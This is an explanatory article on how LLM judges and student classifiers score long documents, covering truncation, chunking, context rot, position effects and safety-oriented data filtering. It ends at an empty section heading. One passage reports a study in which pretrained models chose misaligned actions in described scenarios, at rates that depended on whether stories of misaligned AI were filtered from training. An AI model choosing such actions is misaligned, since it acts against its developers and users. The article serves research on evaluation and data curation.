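# Scoring long documents with LLM judges: truncation, chunking and position effects

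## What does an LLM judge do with a document, and when is the document too long?

An LLM judge is a large language model that receives a written criterion and a text, and returns a score or label. Researchers use LLM judges for work that once needed human raters, such as grading chatbot answers, rating web pages for educational value, and checking documents for hateful passages or dangerous instructions. Most experience with them comes from short texts. But many documents are long, and a long document's score can depend on factors unrelated to the criterion, such as how much of the document the judge received, where the decisive passage appeared, and which formula combined the partial scores.

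### From criterion to score

*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge as a function with two inputs, (e, z) = J(I, C). The instruction I contains the task, the form the judgment should take, and often a rubric that describes what earns each score. The content C is the text to judge, or several texts if the judge compares or ranks them. The output is a judgment z, such as a number, and sometimes an explanation e. Researchers test the judge by comparing z with a reference judgment from human experts.

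*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) prints a complete prompt of this kind, used to score web pages for safety so that a language model could be trained on safer text. The judge is told to assess whether a text suits a general audience, using a scale of six levels. Level 0 is text with nothing unsafe. Mild swearing makes a text a 1, stereotypes about social groups a 3, extremist beliefs or detailed references to illegal activity a 4, and hate speech or violent threats a 5. The judge has to start from 0 and assign the highest level that applies, without adding up points. It returns a short machine-readable record with two fields, the score and a reason of a few words, such as "illegal activity".

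The rule about the highest level matters a lot once texts get long. Under that rule, one paragraph of hate speech makes a text a 5, whether ten or ten thousand harmless words surround it. If the prompt had asked for a sum of points, long documents would have scored higher just because they have more sentences.

*Follow the Gradient* (2026) applies the same rubric and the same rule to exchanges between users and a chatbot. The judge receives the user's request along with the reply, because a reply can look harmless on its own. Likewise, the right score for a passage in a document may change if the surrounding text is removed.

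Judges also make mistakes on short texts. LLaMA 3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, gave a 4 to a cheerful article about motorised sunglasses that opens with a joke about the earth ending in a ball of fire. It listed self-harm and radiation exposure as the reason. GPT-4o rated the same article safe. The LLaMA models that Maini and colleagues tried often assigned a 4 or 5 where human reviewers assigned a 0, and in about a quarter of cases they did not produce the record in the required format. So even a harmless text has some chance of a bad score, and splitting a document into many pieces repeats that risk for each piece.

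### Student classifiers

Running a large model over every document soon becomes too expensive. In *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) wanted to pick out the elementary-school material in FineWeb-Edu, a very large collection of educational web pages. They estimate that labelling the whole collection would have cost about $46 million at the price of Google's Gemini Flash, so they had a judge label a subset and trained much smaller models on the labels. These small models, called student classifiers, learn to predict the judge's score from the text and can then score millions of documents cheaply.

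It is common to train a small classifier on scores from an LLM judge. For a Hindi training set, *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026) used Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to rate 320,000 documents for educational usefulness and toxicity, then trained small classifiers on the ratings. Hugging Face trained its *FineWeb-Edu classifier* on 450,000 scores between 0 and 5 that Llama 3 70B had assigned to web pages, and its *FinePDFs* (2025) extends educational scoring to text from PDF files.

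A student model reproduces its teacher's errors and adds some of its own. The FineWeb-Edu classifier reaches an F1 score of 82% at separating pages that deserve a 3 or more from the rest (F1 combines missed pages and false alarms in one number). But it does badly at the top of the scale. Of 125 test pages that Llama had rated 5, the student rated 85 a 3 and only one a 5. This is a problem for anyone looking for rare, extreme documents. Maini and colleagues tried to counter it in their own students by giving errors on unsafe examples more weight in training, a hundred times more for the larger students, and accepted some loss of precision.

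*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) shows how large the loss of precision can get. It used a safety classifier on a pool of 1.15 trillion tokens. (A token is the unit in which a model reads text, about four characters of English.) A second round of annotation lowered the score of 85% of the documents that the classifier had rated 3, and of 98% of those it had rated 4. Of 975 documents predicted to be "severe", 2.7% were confirmed as severe and 61% were benign, including domain-name records, safety data sheets and source code. These figures cover only documents that the classifier had flagged, so they don't measure how many harmful ones it missed.

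### Why anyone scores documents for alignment

Much of the interest in such criteria comes from AI safety researchers, who have begun to choose training data by content. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text on hazardous biology from a training set so the model would never learn it. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) removed stories and discussion of misaligned AI (AI that acts against what its developers and users want) because they suspected that a model learns from such text how an AI is supposed to behave.

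To test the suspicion, Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, one on ordinary web text and one on the same text after filtering. They then described situations to each model and asked it to choose between two actions, one of them misaligned. On questions they derived from articles about AI safety, the model trained on unfiltered text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time and the filtered one 31%. On questions from a textbook, the rates were 40% and 22%. Adding invented documents about well-behaved AI systems to the unfiltered text worked better than filtering, reducing the 45% to 9%.

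Tice and colleagues filtered documents with a list of keywords instead of an LLM judge. The filter removed any document that contained a name such as "HAL 9000" or "OpenAI", or that contained both a word for an intelligent entity, such as "robot", and a negative word, such as "kills" or "dangerous". They had labelled 230 documents about misaligned AI or about other non-human minds in conflict with people, and they tuned the list to catch all 230 while flagging less than a tenth of the training data. It flagged 9.30% of the data for the main stage of training and 7.88% for a shorter, later stage.

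The keyword filter also removed a good deal of harmless text. Tice and colleagues call the method probably unsuitable for production use and mention classifiers built from language models as a more precise successor. LLM judges and the student models trained from them are classifiers of this kind. The keyword method also has a problem with length. It searches the full text of a document and doesn't require "robot" and "dangerous" to appear near each other, so a long document is more likely to match by accident than a short one. This is a simple case of a length confound, in which scores depend on length in a way that does not reflect the quality one wants to measure.

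One of the flagged documents is a podcast transcript. Most of the passage that Tice and colleagues reproduce advertises a free course on professional networking, but near the end the guest remarks that humans would be in permanent "genocidal conflict" with any other species of equal intelligence. GPT-5.1 also filtered the document in a separate check. Whether that was correct depends on whether the criterion applies to any part of a document or to the document as a whole.

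### Two limits on length

A document can be too long for a judge in two ways, and only one of them is easy to notice.

The context window is the largest number of tokens a model accepts at once. Anthropic's *Context windows* includes the model's response in this total, so the room for the document is always somewhat smaller than the advertised figure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens and a maximum input of 922,000, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lists a window of 1 million. At four characters per token, 922,000 tokens is about 3.7 million characters, or several long novels, so very few single documents will exceed the window of a leading model.

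If a text exceeds the limit, the software has to refuse it or cut it. The documentation of OpenAI's Ruby library describes both behaviours. By default, an over-long request fails with an error. With truncation set to "auto", the software drops items from the beginning of the conversation until the rest fits. This could seriously affect judging, because the criterion may be dropped if it is in an earlier message than the document.

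A model's accuracy can start to fall well before its context window is full. Anthropic writes in its documentation that accuracy and recall degrade as the number of tokens grows, and calls this "context rot". Chroma's *Context Rot* reports that 18 models of the GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 generation became less reliable with longer input, even on simple tasks. A judge's reliable length is the length up to which it is about as accurate as on short texts.

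The gap between the two limits can be wide. GLM-4.6 has an official window of 198,000 tokens. When *LongBench Pro* (2026) tested it on samples of nearly 190,000 tokens, its output became unstable and its scores dropped sharply, so the benchmark switched to truncating the model's input at 120,000 tokens. This kind of failure produces no error message. The model still returns an answer in the right format, and a user who does not already know the correct answer has little way to tell that something went wrong.

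No data sheet lists the length up to which an LLM judge is reliable, and users would have to measure it for each judge and each criterion. There is little evidence because most tests of judges use short texts. Chen and colleagues list seven earlier benchmarks in which the texts to be judged average between 94 and 446 tokens. The texts in their own benchmark average 9,249.7 tokens.

For student classifiers, the window is often the tighter limit. The FineWeb-Edu classifier builds on a family of text models from Snowflake, which lists their regular context as 512 tokens, roughly a page. The sample code that Hugging Face supplies with the classifier truncates anything longer. If the student's teacher had a far larger window, the labels become misleading. For example, a judge may read a whole document and give it a 5 because of a harmful paragraph on page ten. A student that receives only the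 first page then learns to give that harmless page a 5.

### Three ways out, and three kinds of criterion

One can give the judge the whole document and accept whatever accuracy it has at that length. One can truncate the document, showing the judge only part of it, usually the beginning. Or one can split the document into consecutive chunks, have the judge score each chunk separately, and combine the scores with an aggregation rule such as the mean, the minimum or the maximum. Maini and colleagues used this last method with their students, cutting each text into chunks of the length that the student could take and keeping the highest score.

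Truncation takes little compute, but the judge never sees the removed text. Chunking covers the whole document, but the judge reads each passage without its surrounding context. How much these drawbacks matter depends on the criterion, and there are three kinds of criteria.

A presence criterion is one that a document meets if any passage in it does, for example "contains instructions for making a nerve agent". The main risk is a miss. A method that skips some pages, or lets harmless pages dilute the score, will fail on the documents that matter. False alarms are also a risk, since one wrongly flagged chunk is enough to flag the whole document. The rubric of Maini and colleagues is a presence criterion because of its rule about the highest level.

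An average criterion, such as "is mostly hostile to AI", concerns the text as a whole. Missing one paragraph does little harm to the score. The score goes wrong when the judge sees an unrepresentative sample, such as the polite introduction to an angry book, or when a rule lets one extreme chunk override all the others. The podcast transcript would probably have stayed in the training data under a criterion like this.

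Whole-document criteria concern how the parts of a document relate to one another. Chen and colleagues name overall organisation, consistency between sections, and coverage across subtopics. If a report gives a budget of $2 million on page 3 and $5 million on page 40, a judge that reads the pages separately cannot find the contradiction, even if it judges each page accurately.

The calculations from here on use an invented report of 20,000 tokens. It is clean apart from one offending passage of 300 tokens, or 1.5% of the text, that starts at token 9,000. The report is split into ten chunks of 2,000 tokens, and the passage falls entirely within the fifth. A judge scores each chunk for severity from 0 to 10. Clean chunks score 2 on average with a standard deviation of 1, so most score between 1 and 3. The average of 2 represents the kind of background suspicion seen with the sunglasses article.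 The chunk with the passage scores 8.

A student that receives only the first 512 tokens gets less than 3% of this report and stops long before the passage. Even ModernBERT, a small model that both Li and colleagues and O'Brien and colleagues used for their classifiers, has a window of 8,192 tokens and would stop about 800 tokens before the passage. The right score is about 8 if the question is whether the report contains anything severe, but not much above 2 if the question is how severe the report is on the whole. The ten chunk scores don't help if the question is whether the report's sections contradict each other.

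## How much does a judge's accuracy fall as the document gets longer?

A judge may do worse on forty-page reports than on one-page summaries for reasons other than length. Long reports often cover harder subjects, and human experts may find them harder to grade too. To isolate the effect of length, researchers have to keep the text or the question the same and change only how much the judge receives at once.

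### The same text in larger pieces

Domhan and Zhu (2025), in *Same evaluation, more tokens*, did this with machine translation. They used English-to-German, English-to-Spanish and Japanese-to-Chinese translations in which human annotators had marked the errors. The judge receives the original and the translation and lists every error it finds, with a type (such as mistranslation) and a severity. Each severity has a weight, and the score is the sum of the errors' weights. The judges were late-2024 versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

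Each judge received the same material in three sizes. The smallest pieces were passages of one or a few sentences, averaging 103 tokens for original and translation together. Whole documents averaged 507 tokens, and random groups of five documents averaged 2,713. The judges found significantly fewer errors when they received a whole document than when they received it passage by passage, even though the sentences were the same.

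Domhan and Zhu also measured the share of translation system pairs that the judges ranked in the same order as human annotators. That share fell with document length for Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o. Rankings can stay correct even when a judge misses many errors, as long as it misses the same proportion, such as half, for every system. Those missed errors still matter to anyone who filters documents by a fixed threshold, because each one makes a document look better than it is.

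The likely cause is that chatbots usually write short answers. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet listed the errors in a whole document, its answer averaged about 300 tokens. When it went through the same documents passage by passage, its lists added up to about 1,000 tokens. In a collection of ordinary chats with language models, 99% of answers were shorter than 516 tokens. A complete list of errors would have been much longer than nearly all of those answers, and the models seem to have stopped early.

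Domhan and Zhu tried several remedies. The standard prompt contains three worked examples, each about as long as a short passage, which might encourage judges to produce short lists of errors. So they replaced these with five examples roughly as long as the text to be judged. The judges then listed only slightly more errors in long texts, and ranking accuracy still dropped significantly. Five examples of 2,713 tokens also add more than 13,000 tokens to every request.

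Judging one sentence at a time worked much better. The judge still receives the full original and the full translation, but is asked for the errors in only one sentence per request. Each answer can be short, and the judge can still look up what a pronoun refers to. The number of errors the judges reported varied far less across the three sizes, especially for GPT-4o. On long texts, the passages they marked also overlapped more with those marked by human annotators. However, this method can miss a whole sentence left out of the translation, because no request covers it.

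The main cost is repetition, because every request contains the whole document. The invented report of 20,000 tokens would have about 800 sentences at 25 tokens each, so the judge would have to process 16 million tokens instead of 20,000. Prompt caching reduces the bill, since the provider can reuse its processing of the part that all the requests share. One could also ask about one chunk at a time with the full report in view, which would take ten requests and 200,000 tokens, but Domhan and Zhu did not test this. (Sending the chunks one after another in a single conversation is another way to preserve some context.)

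The last remedy was fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of the task. Domhan and Zhu trained GPT-4o on 43,307 annotated examples in all three sizes, taken from the previous year's data. The tuned model found a similar number of errors at every size and its ranking accuracy stayed high, even for language pairs that were not in the training data. It also needs only one request per text. But fine-tuning requires annotated examples, and few people have thousands of long documents with expert labels for a criterion like "contains hazardous knowledge".

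The tuned model listed fewer errors in short passages and single documents than the other methods, but this didn't make its rankings worse. So a judge doesn't have to find every error to rank well. Being equally strict at every length seems to matter more.

It is less clear how these results apply to a judge that returns only a score. Such a judge doesn't write a list of errors that it could cut short, and under a presence criterion it could stop at the first offending passage. Domhan and Zhu also asked for an overall score from 0 to 100, and this did not make the judges more accurate on long texts. But the judges gave that score after listing the errors, so an incomplete list could have distorted it. The longest texts were also less than a seventh as long as the invented report.

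### The same question in a longer text

Chroma tested much longer inputs, up to each model's full context window. Its researchers hid a sentence in a collection of essays or scientific papers and asked a question that only this sentence answered. One question was about the best writing advice the author had received from a college classmate, and the answer was to write every week. The researchers kept the question and the sentence the same while adding irrelevant text, so any decline in accuracy had to come from the added text. Chroma has a commercial interest in showing that long inputs cause trouble, because it sells retrieval tools, which pick out relevant passages so that a model doesn't have to read everything. However, it did publish the code for its experiments.

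The position of the hidden sentence made no notable difference in this test. But the 18 models' accuracy fell more steeply as the input got longer when the question and the hidden sentence were less similar in meaning, even for models that answered such questions well on short inputs. This matters for judging because a criterion seldom resembles the passage that meets it. For example, instructions for making a nerve agent may consist of temperatures and quantities, with no mention of a weapon.

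Chroma also tested near misses, such as a sentence about the best writing tip from a college professor. One near miss lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the drop grew as the input got longer. A long textbook on chemical safety would contain many near misses for a judge looking for weapons instructions.

In a more realistic test, the models answered 306 questions about past conversations between a user and an assistant. They received either the full history, about 113,000 tokens on average, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did better with the short version. Reasoning before the answer helped at both lengths but didn't close the gap. The gap was widest for the Claude models, largely because they often replied that the history did not contain the information. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, failed to give the number of days between a gardening workshop and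 the planting of some tomatoes, though both dates were in the text. A judge that makes this mistake when checking whether a document contains harmful content would pass a harmful document as clean.

Chroma also asked models to copy a long run of one repeated word with a single different word somewhere in it. The answer has to be as long as the input, and every model copied less accurately as the sequence grew. This fits Domhan and Zhu's suspicion that long answers are difficult in themselves.

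These results date from July 2025 and concern answering questions and copying text. Applying a criterion to a whole document could be easier or harder. Tests that plant harmful sentences in long inputs are closer to that task, but they also vary where the sentences appear, which needs separate treatment.

### Documents that are long to begin with

Chen and colleagues instead collected documents that were already long. Their benchmark, LongJudgeBench (June 2026), contains 1,966 texts from six datasets, with labels from human experts. For most datasets, accuracy is the share of pairs in which the judge and the experts prefer the same text. In the dataset of worked solutions, the judge decides whether the final answer is correct.

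Judges did poorly overall, and the best result in any setting was 67%, for Qwen3-Max with a reference answer. With no rubric and no reference answer, GLM-5.1 was the most accurate at 61%, followed by DeepSeek-V4-Flash at 60%, Kimi-K2.6 at 59% and Qwen3-Max at 58%. GPT-5.2 reached 46% and GPT-4o-mini 39%. Guessing would give about 50% on a pair, but a judge can score lower because wrongly declared ties, refusals and requests that exceed the model's context window all count as errors.

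Those averages don't show the effect of length, so Chen and colleagues sorted each dataset by length, divided it into four equal groups, and measured the four strongest judges' accuracy in each group.

| Dataset | Texts to judge | Mean length in tokens | Accuracy from the shortest to the longest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealDeepResearch | research reports with tables and figures | 10,131 | generally falls |
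| SurGE | surveys of scientific literature | 28,758 | generally falls |
| VerifyBench | worked solutions with a final answer | 3,053 | generally falls |
| DeepResearch Bench | research reports in plain text | 18,013 | peaks around the second group |
| WritingPreferenceBench | creative writing | 3,509 | does not fall, and rises for some judges |
| MA | clinical reviews | 4,764 | no clear pattern |

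Accuracy therefore fell as documents got longer in three of the six datasets. Length in tokens doesn't explain the difference between datasets. Accuracy fell on worked solutions of about 3,000 tokens but not on creative writing of about the same length, and it showed no steady decline on the plain-text research reports, which were much longer than either.

Even where accuracy does fall, length may not be the cause. Longer worked solutions, for example, probably belong to harder problems. In SurGE, the kind of comparison also changes with length. Each topic has one survey written by humans, averaging about 23,400 tokens, and three written by automated systems. A simple baseline system averaged about 2,200 tokens, and two more elaborate systems averaged 42,400 and 47,000. Chen and colleagues measured the length of a pair by the average of its two texts. Going by these figures, the shortest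 group must consist mostly of comparisons between the human survey and the baseline, and the longest mostly of comparisons between the two elaborate systems. It is probably easier to see that an expert's survey beats a crude one than to choose between two similar machine-written surveys, so accuracy could fall from the shortest group to the longest even if the judge handled every length equally well.

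The clarity of the task also made a large difference. On DeepResearch Bench, a rubric raised the judges' average accuracy from 55% to 71%. Expert agreement there was only 68%, so perfect accuracy wasn't a realistic target. On clinical reviews, however, rubrics made the judges less accurate.

Chen and colleagues describe a failure that is more likely with long texts. A user had asked how to simulate an external electric field around a catalyst when the orientation of the molecule is uncertain. Most of the roughly 12,000-token response covered the general use of simulation software. Only a few sentences dealt with the uncertain orientation, which was the point of the question. Qwen3-Max gave the response 9.26 out of 10, while the human score was 5.87. The judge gave credit for a large amount of relevant-looking material that failed to answer the question, rather than overlooking a passage.

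### Short answers checked against long sources

A judge may also use a long text only as evidence for scoring a short one, for example when deciding which of two brief answers about a novel is correct. This is probably easier than applying a criterion to a long document, because the question and answers indicate what to look for. Missing a passage can cause errors in both tasks, but accuracy on one isn't a measure of accuracy on the other.

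In *LONGRM*, Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025) built Long-RewardBench, a benchmark for this task with sources of up to 128,000 tokens. To get a good and a bad answer to the same question, they often had a model write the weaker answer from a source with part removed or distracting text added. They used automatic measures to decide which answer was better, such as word overlap with a reference summary when the answers were summaries. These labels are cheaper than expert judgments but less trustworthy.

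In an initial test of four open models, accuracy was high for sources under 1,000 tokens and fell below 50% at 4,000. In one task, Llama-3.3-70B scored 0% at 128,000 tokens. Guessing between two answers would give 50%, so 0% suggests the model had stopped returning usable verdicts. Tang and colleagues found that models given long inputs often ignored the required format or gave an explanation that contradicted their verdict. A user could at least detect a malformed answer automatically and ask again.

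A larger test with more kinds of tasks gave more mixed results. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell from 75% at 4,000 tokens to 37% at 128,000, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-72B did best at 128,000, with 81% each. These two models are unlikely to judge better when they have more to read, and the mix of tasks also changes with length. Across the whole benchmark, questions about a single document rise from 4% of the items at 4,000 tokens to 45% at 128,000, while safety tasks fall from 24% to none. Gemini got only 38% of the safety tasks right, so removing them would by itself raise its score.

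*To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, November 2026) tested newer judges, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, on a sample of the same benchmark. It also tested decision models, which return a choice with a probability and write no text. One of these, Kev-4B, is small, with 4 billion parameters. The table combines these results with those of Tang and colleagues. The two sets of rows use different selections of items, so comparisons within a row are safer than comparisons between rows.

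| Judge | Tested by | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Tang and colleagues | 74.9 | 59.7 | 44.5 | 32.8 | 45.7 | 36.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Tang and colleagues | 61.4 | 57.1 | 59.6 | 64.2 | 69.8 | 80.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Tang and colleagues | 57.9 | 49.0 | 57.5 | 56.5 | 64.7 | 80.9 |
| Kev-4B | Subramanian | 78.0 | 59.3 | 56.2 | 56.1 | 44.4 | – |
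| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Subramanian | 72.9 | 76.3 | 75.0 | 58.5 | 55.6 | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | Subramanian | 79.7 | 71.2 | 64.6 | 73.2 | 66.7 | – |
| GPT-5.6, without reasoning | Subramanian | 83.1 | 84.7 | 72.9 | 80.5 | 88.9 | – |

*Accuracy in percent by length of the source in tokens. Guessing gives 50%.*

At 4,000 tokens, Kev-4B was about as accurate as the much larger models. At 8,000, its accuracy had fallen by almost 20 points, and from there on it was not far above guessing. GPT-5.6 showed no steady decline. Over all the items that Kev-4B could process, GPT-5.6 got 81% right, Opus 72%, Haiku 71% and Kev-4B 62.5%. Letting GPT-5.6 reason first raised its accuracy by only about a point.

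The samples are small, with 59 pairs at 4,000 tokens, 41 at 32,000 and only nine at 64,000, where a single pair changes the result by 11 points. Kev-4B's drop in accuracy between 4,000 and 32,000 tokens is so large that it is unlikely to be due to chance. Opus's smaller drop could easily be due to chance, and it is uncertain whether Haiku's is. The strongest judge in this test shows no sign of a decline up to 32,000 tokens, and there is too little data to tell what happens beyond that.

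Opus scored 95% on JudgeBench, which uses short texts, and GPT-5.6 without reasoning scored 84%, but Opus did worse than GPT-5.6 on the benchmark with long sources. The two benchmarks contain different tasks, so length may not be the only reason for the reversal. Still, choosing a judge for long documents by its results on short ones could mean choosing the wrong model.

Tang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, and raised its accuracy at 128,000 tokens from 25% to 87%. To get reliable training labels, they had a strong model judge the answers from only the relevant passages, then put the irrelevant text back around those passages. A second stage of training rewarded verdicts that agreed with their explanations. The whole process took at most 36 hours on eight processors for a model of this size. After training, accuracy on an ordinary benchmark of short texts fell from 81.5% to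 78.1%.

This matters most for scoring at scale, because student classifiers are usually even smaller than Kev-4B, and GPT-5.6's stable results are weak evidence of how they will perform. Subramanian suggests selecting the relevant passages before giving a smaller decision model a long input. But finding the relevant passage is most of the work of scoring a presence criterion.

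## Does it matter where in the document the decisive passage sits?

A judge may flag an offending paragraph on page 1 of a report but miss the same paragraph on page 20. If only the paragraph's position has changed, the difference is a position effect.

Researchers use the term "position bias" for two different problems. When a judge compares two answers, it may favour the one it reads first, which researchers can check fairly easily by swapping the answers and asking again. When a judge scores a single long document, it may give a passage more or less weight depending on where the passage appears. This effect is harder to check, because moving a paragraph from page 20 to page 1 usually spoils the document.

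### The dip in the middle

The best-known evidence comes from question answering. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave a model 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each with 10, 20 or 30 short passages from Wikipedia. Exactly one passage contained the answer. A search system supplied the others, which were on the same topic but did not contain the answer. The researchers then varied whether the passage with the answer came first, last or somewhere in between.

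"Lost in the Middle" tested language models on questions whose answer was in one of several passages. The models were GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 1.3, each in standard and longer-context versions, and two open models, MPT-30B-Instruct and LongChat-13B. Accuracy was usually highest when the answer was near the beginning or end and lowest when it was in the middle. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy could drop by more than 20%. It answered 88.3% of questions correctly when given only the passage with the answer and 56.1% when given no passages. With 20 or 30 passages and the answer in the worst position, it did worse than with no passages.

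These inputs were short, with no passage over 100 tokens, so 20 passages came to about 2,000 tokens, the length of one chunk of the invented report. A longer context window didn't help either. When the input fitted both the shorter-context and longer-context versions of a model, their curves were almost identical.

Liu and colleagues also tried a task that requires no understanding. The model received up to 300 pairs of random strings and had to return the partner of a given string. Both versions of Claude were nearly perfect, but GPT-3.5-Turbo and MPT-30B-Instruct again did worst in the middle. Putting the question both before and after the pairs made performance nearly perfect, but the same change hardly affected the curve in the task with Wikipedia passages. Stating a criterion both before and after a document adds little text, but these results give only modest hope that it would remove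 a position effect.

The U-shaped curve changes when inputs get much longer. *HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark used to test 59 models, placed the answer at six evenly spaced depths in inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. Models generally did best when the answer was near the end. Some, such as Llama 3 and Llama 3.2, still had an advantage at the beginning, but on long inputs models often did better with the answer in the middle than at the start. The advantage at the start therefore tends to disappear, and it isn't safe to assume a judge will notice whatever comes first.

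The dip may have faded in newer models, since position made no notable difference in Chroma's test from July 2025. But searching for one planted sentence may be too easy a test. Yen and colleagues found that most of their models scored either perfectly or close to zero on the simplest version of it, and that the results were a poor guide to performance on more realistic tasks. A judge could find a fact equally well anywhere in a report and still miss a harmful paragraph in the middle. These experiments also include no models newer than 2025, so they can't show whether GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1 does worse on passages in the middle.

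### Where position effects come from

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in layers. In each layer, the model updates its representation of every token by mixing in information from other tokens. The weights in this mix are called attention.

Most LLM judges have a causal mask, a rule that lets each token draw only on itself and on earlier tokens. The mask stops the model from using later tokens when it is trained to predict the next one. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) notes that for a long time researchers did little to analyse how the mask changes the flow of information. Because of the mask, every later token can draw on the first token, but no other token can draw on the last.

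Suppose a text has four tokens, and each token gives equal attention to itself and everything before it. After one layer, the fourth token's representation contains 25% of each token. In the second layer, it again takes a quarter from each position, but the positions after the first are now mixtures. Token 1 makes up all of the first position, half of the second, a third of the third and a quarter of the fourth. Its share of the fourth token's representation is therefore (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) / 4, or 52%, while token 4's share has dropped to 6%. After a third layer, token 1's share would be 72%.

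*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) derives this effect more generally, showing that the causal mask's bias towards early positions strengthens as the number of layers grows. The first few tokens also tend to receive far more attention than the rest. Researchers call this phenomenon attention sinks, and *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) links it to the same bias.

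A second mechanism favours the end of the document. Many position encodings, the methods models use to represent token order, weaken attention between tokens that are far apart. When a judge starts to write its verdict, the end of the document is usually much closer than the beginning, so attention to the end is weakened less. According to *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, this weakening with distance within each layer partly offsets the cumulative advantage of early tokens.

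The table shows how the two mechanisms could produce a U-shaped curve. The third row shows the pattern if attention halves with every step back from the fourth token, and the last row shows the result if a model draws equally on the patterns in the two rows above.

| Pattern of attention | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, one layer | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Equal, two layers | 52% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
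| Halving with distance, one layer | 7% | 13% | 27% | 53% |
| Half of each of the two rows above | 29% | 20% | 21% | 30% |

Real models have dozens of layers, and their attention depends on what the tokens mean, so the percentages only illustrate the direction of each effect. A different balance between the two effects would give a curve that favours mainly the beginning or mainly the end.

Training data may also contribute. In ordinary text, the next word depends heavily on the words just before it, while titles and opening paragraphs indicate the topic of the rest. A model could therefore learn to rely on both ends of its input. Liu and colleagues found the U-shaped pattern even in models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, so instruction tuning can't be the only cause.

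They also tested encoder-decoder models, whose encoders read the input without a causal mask. Position made relatively little difference to these models when the input was no longer than their training texts, but the U-shaped pattern returned on longer inputs. This suggests that the causal mask contributes to the pattern, but that a model without one can still do worse when the passage is in the middle. Student classifiers built on ModernBERT also read without a causal mask, so they may be less sensitive to position than an LLM judge, at least on inputs no longer than their training texts.

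If uneven attention causes the dip, correcting it should improve accuracy in the middle. *Found in the Middle* (2024) tested this by adjusting attention to remove the part due to position. It gave two small models, Vicuna-7B and Tulu-2-7B, 10 or 20 documents with one correct source. The correction helped in 22 of 24 cases and added 6 to 15 percentage points when the correct source was in the middle. This is good evidence that uneven attention is a cause, at least in those models. But the method requires access to a model's internal calculations, which users of a commercial judge don't have.

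### Harmful sentences in different places

Looking up an answer is only a rough substitute for judging. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, ran a test much closer to a presence criterion. They mixed sentences that human annotators had labelled as hate speech, offensive language or toxic content with harmless sentences from the same datasets. The judge received a definition of the harm and a numbered list of sentences, and had to return the numbers of the harmful ones.

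The texts were artificial. Most of the sentences came from tweets and Wikipedia comments, averaged about 30 tokens, and were unrelated to one another. This let Ghorbanpour and Fraser change one factor at a time, but also removed the context that a judge would have in a real document. They ran each setting 128 times with different sentences. The judges were Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, which are small by current standards.

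Each input in the position test was 1,500 tokens long, or about fifty sentences, and about a dozen of those sentences were harmful. The harmful sentences were all in the first, middle or last third of the list, or were spread throughout. Llama and Qwen detected harmful sentences best in the first third, less well in the middle, and worst in the last third. Mistral showed the same pattern on hate speech, but it detected offensive and toxic sentences slightly better in the middle third than in the first.

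Ghorbanpour and Fraser suggest that Mistral's sliding-window attention, which limits how far back each token can attend, might explain the exception. That is doubtful because they tested version 0.3, and Yen and colleagues list that version as using full attention and only version 0.1 as having a sliding window.

They plot recall (the share of harmful sentences that the judge finds) for long inputs but don't give the exact values. They do give the exact recall for a baseline in which the judge read one sentence at a time.

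| Judge | Hate speech | Offensive language | Toxic content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 89.1% | 89.4% | 98.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 70.5% | 77.3% | 94.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 90.0% | 84.5% | 97.5% |

*Recall on single sentences.*

Llama's recall on long inputs stayed below this baseline. But the baseline overstates the judges' accuracy, because they also flagged many harmless sentences. Llama flagged 71% of the sentences in the hate speech dataset, while the annotators had labelled only 38% as hate speech. With a long list, it flagged a number much closer to the true one, but often chose the wrong sentences. Ghorbanpour and Fraser suggest that the list helps the judge estimate how many sentences are harmful but doesn't help it much to identify them. Mistaking which sentences are harmful could be acceptable for an average criterion, but it is a serious weakness for a presence criterion.

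They also varied the share of harmful sentences from 5% to 50%. Recall on the harmful sentences, which matters most to someone who mainly wants to avoid missing harmful text, kept rising up to 50%. So did precision (the share of flagged sentences that are harmful). According to their abstract, performance peaks at 25% and declines when harmful content is sparse or dominant, but this is true only of macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the judge handles harmful and harmless sentences. Macro-F1 levelled off or fell above 25% because the judges flagged more of the harmless sentences.

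In another experiment, they kept the number of harmful sentences fixed and added harmless ones, up to a total of 200 sentences. Both precision and recall fell. Some of the drop in precision is expected, because more harmless sentences create more chances for false alarms. But recall would have stayed the same if the judge had treated each sentence independently, so the drop in recall is clear evidence of dilution.

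The offending passage makes up only 1.5% of the invented report, below the 5% minimum in the experimental design (although the abstract mentions 1%). It would probably be harder for a small judge to detect than the harmful sentences in these tests. Position could matter more or less for this single passage than it did in the position test, which used a dense cluster of harmful sentences.

### Errors in financial documents and research papers

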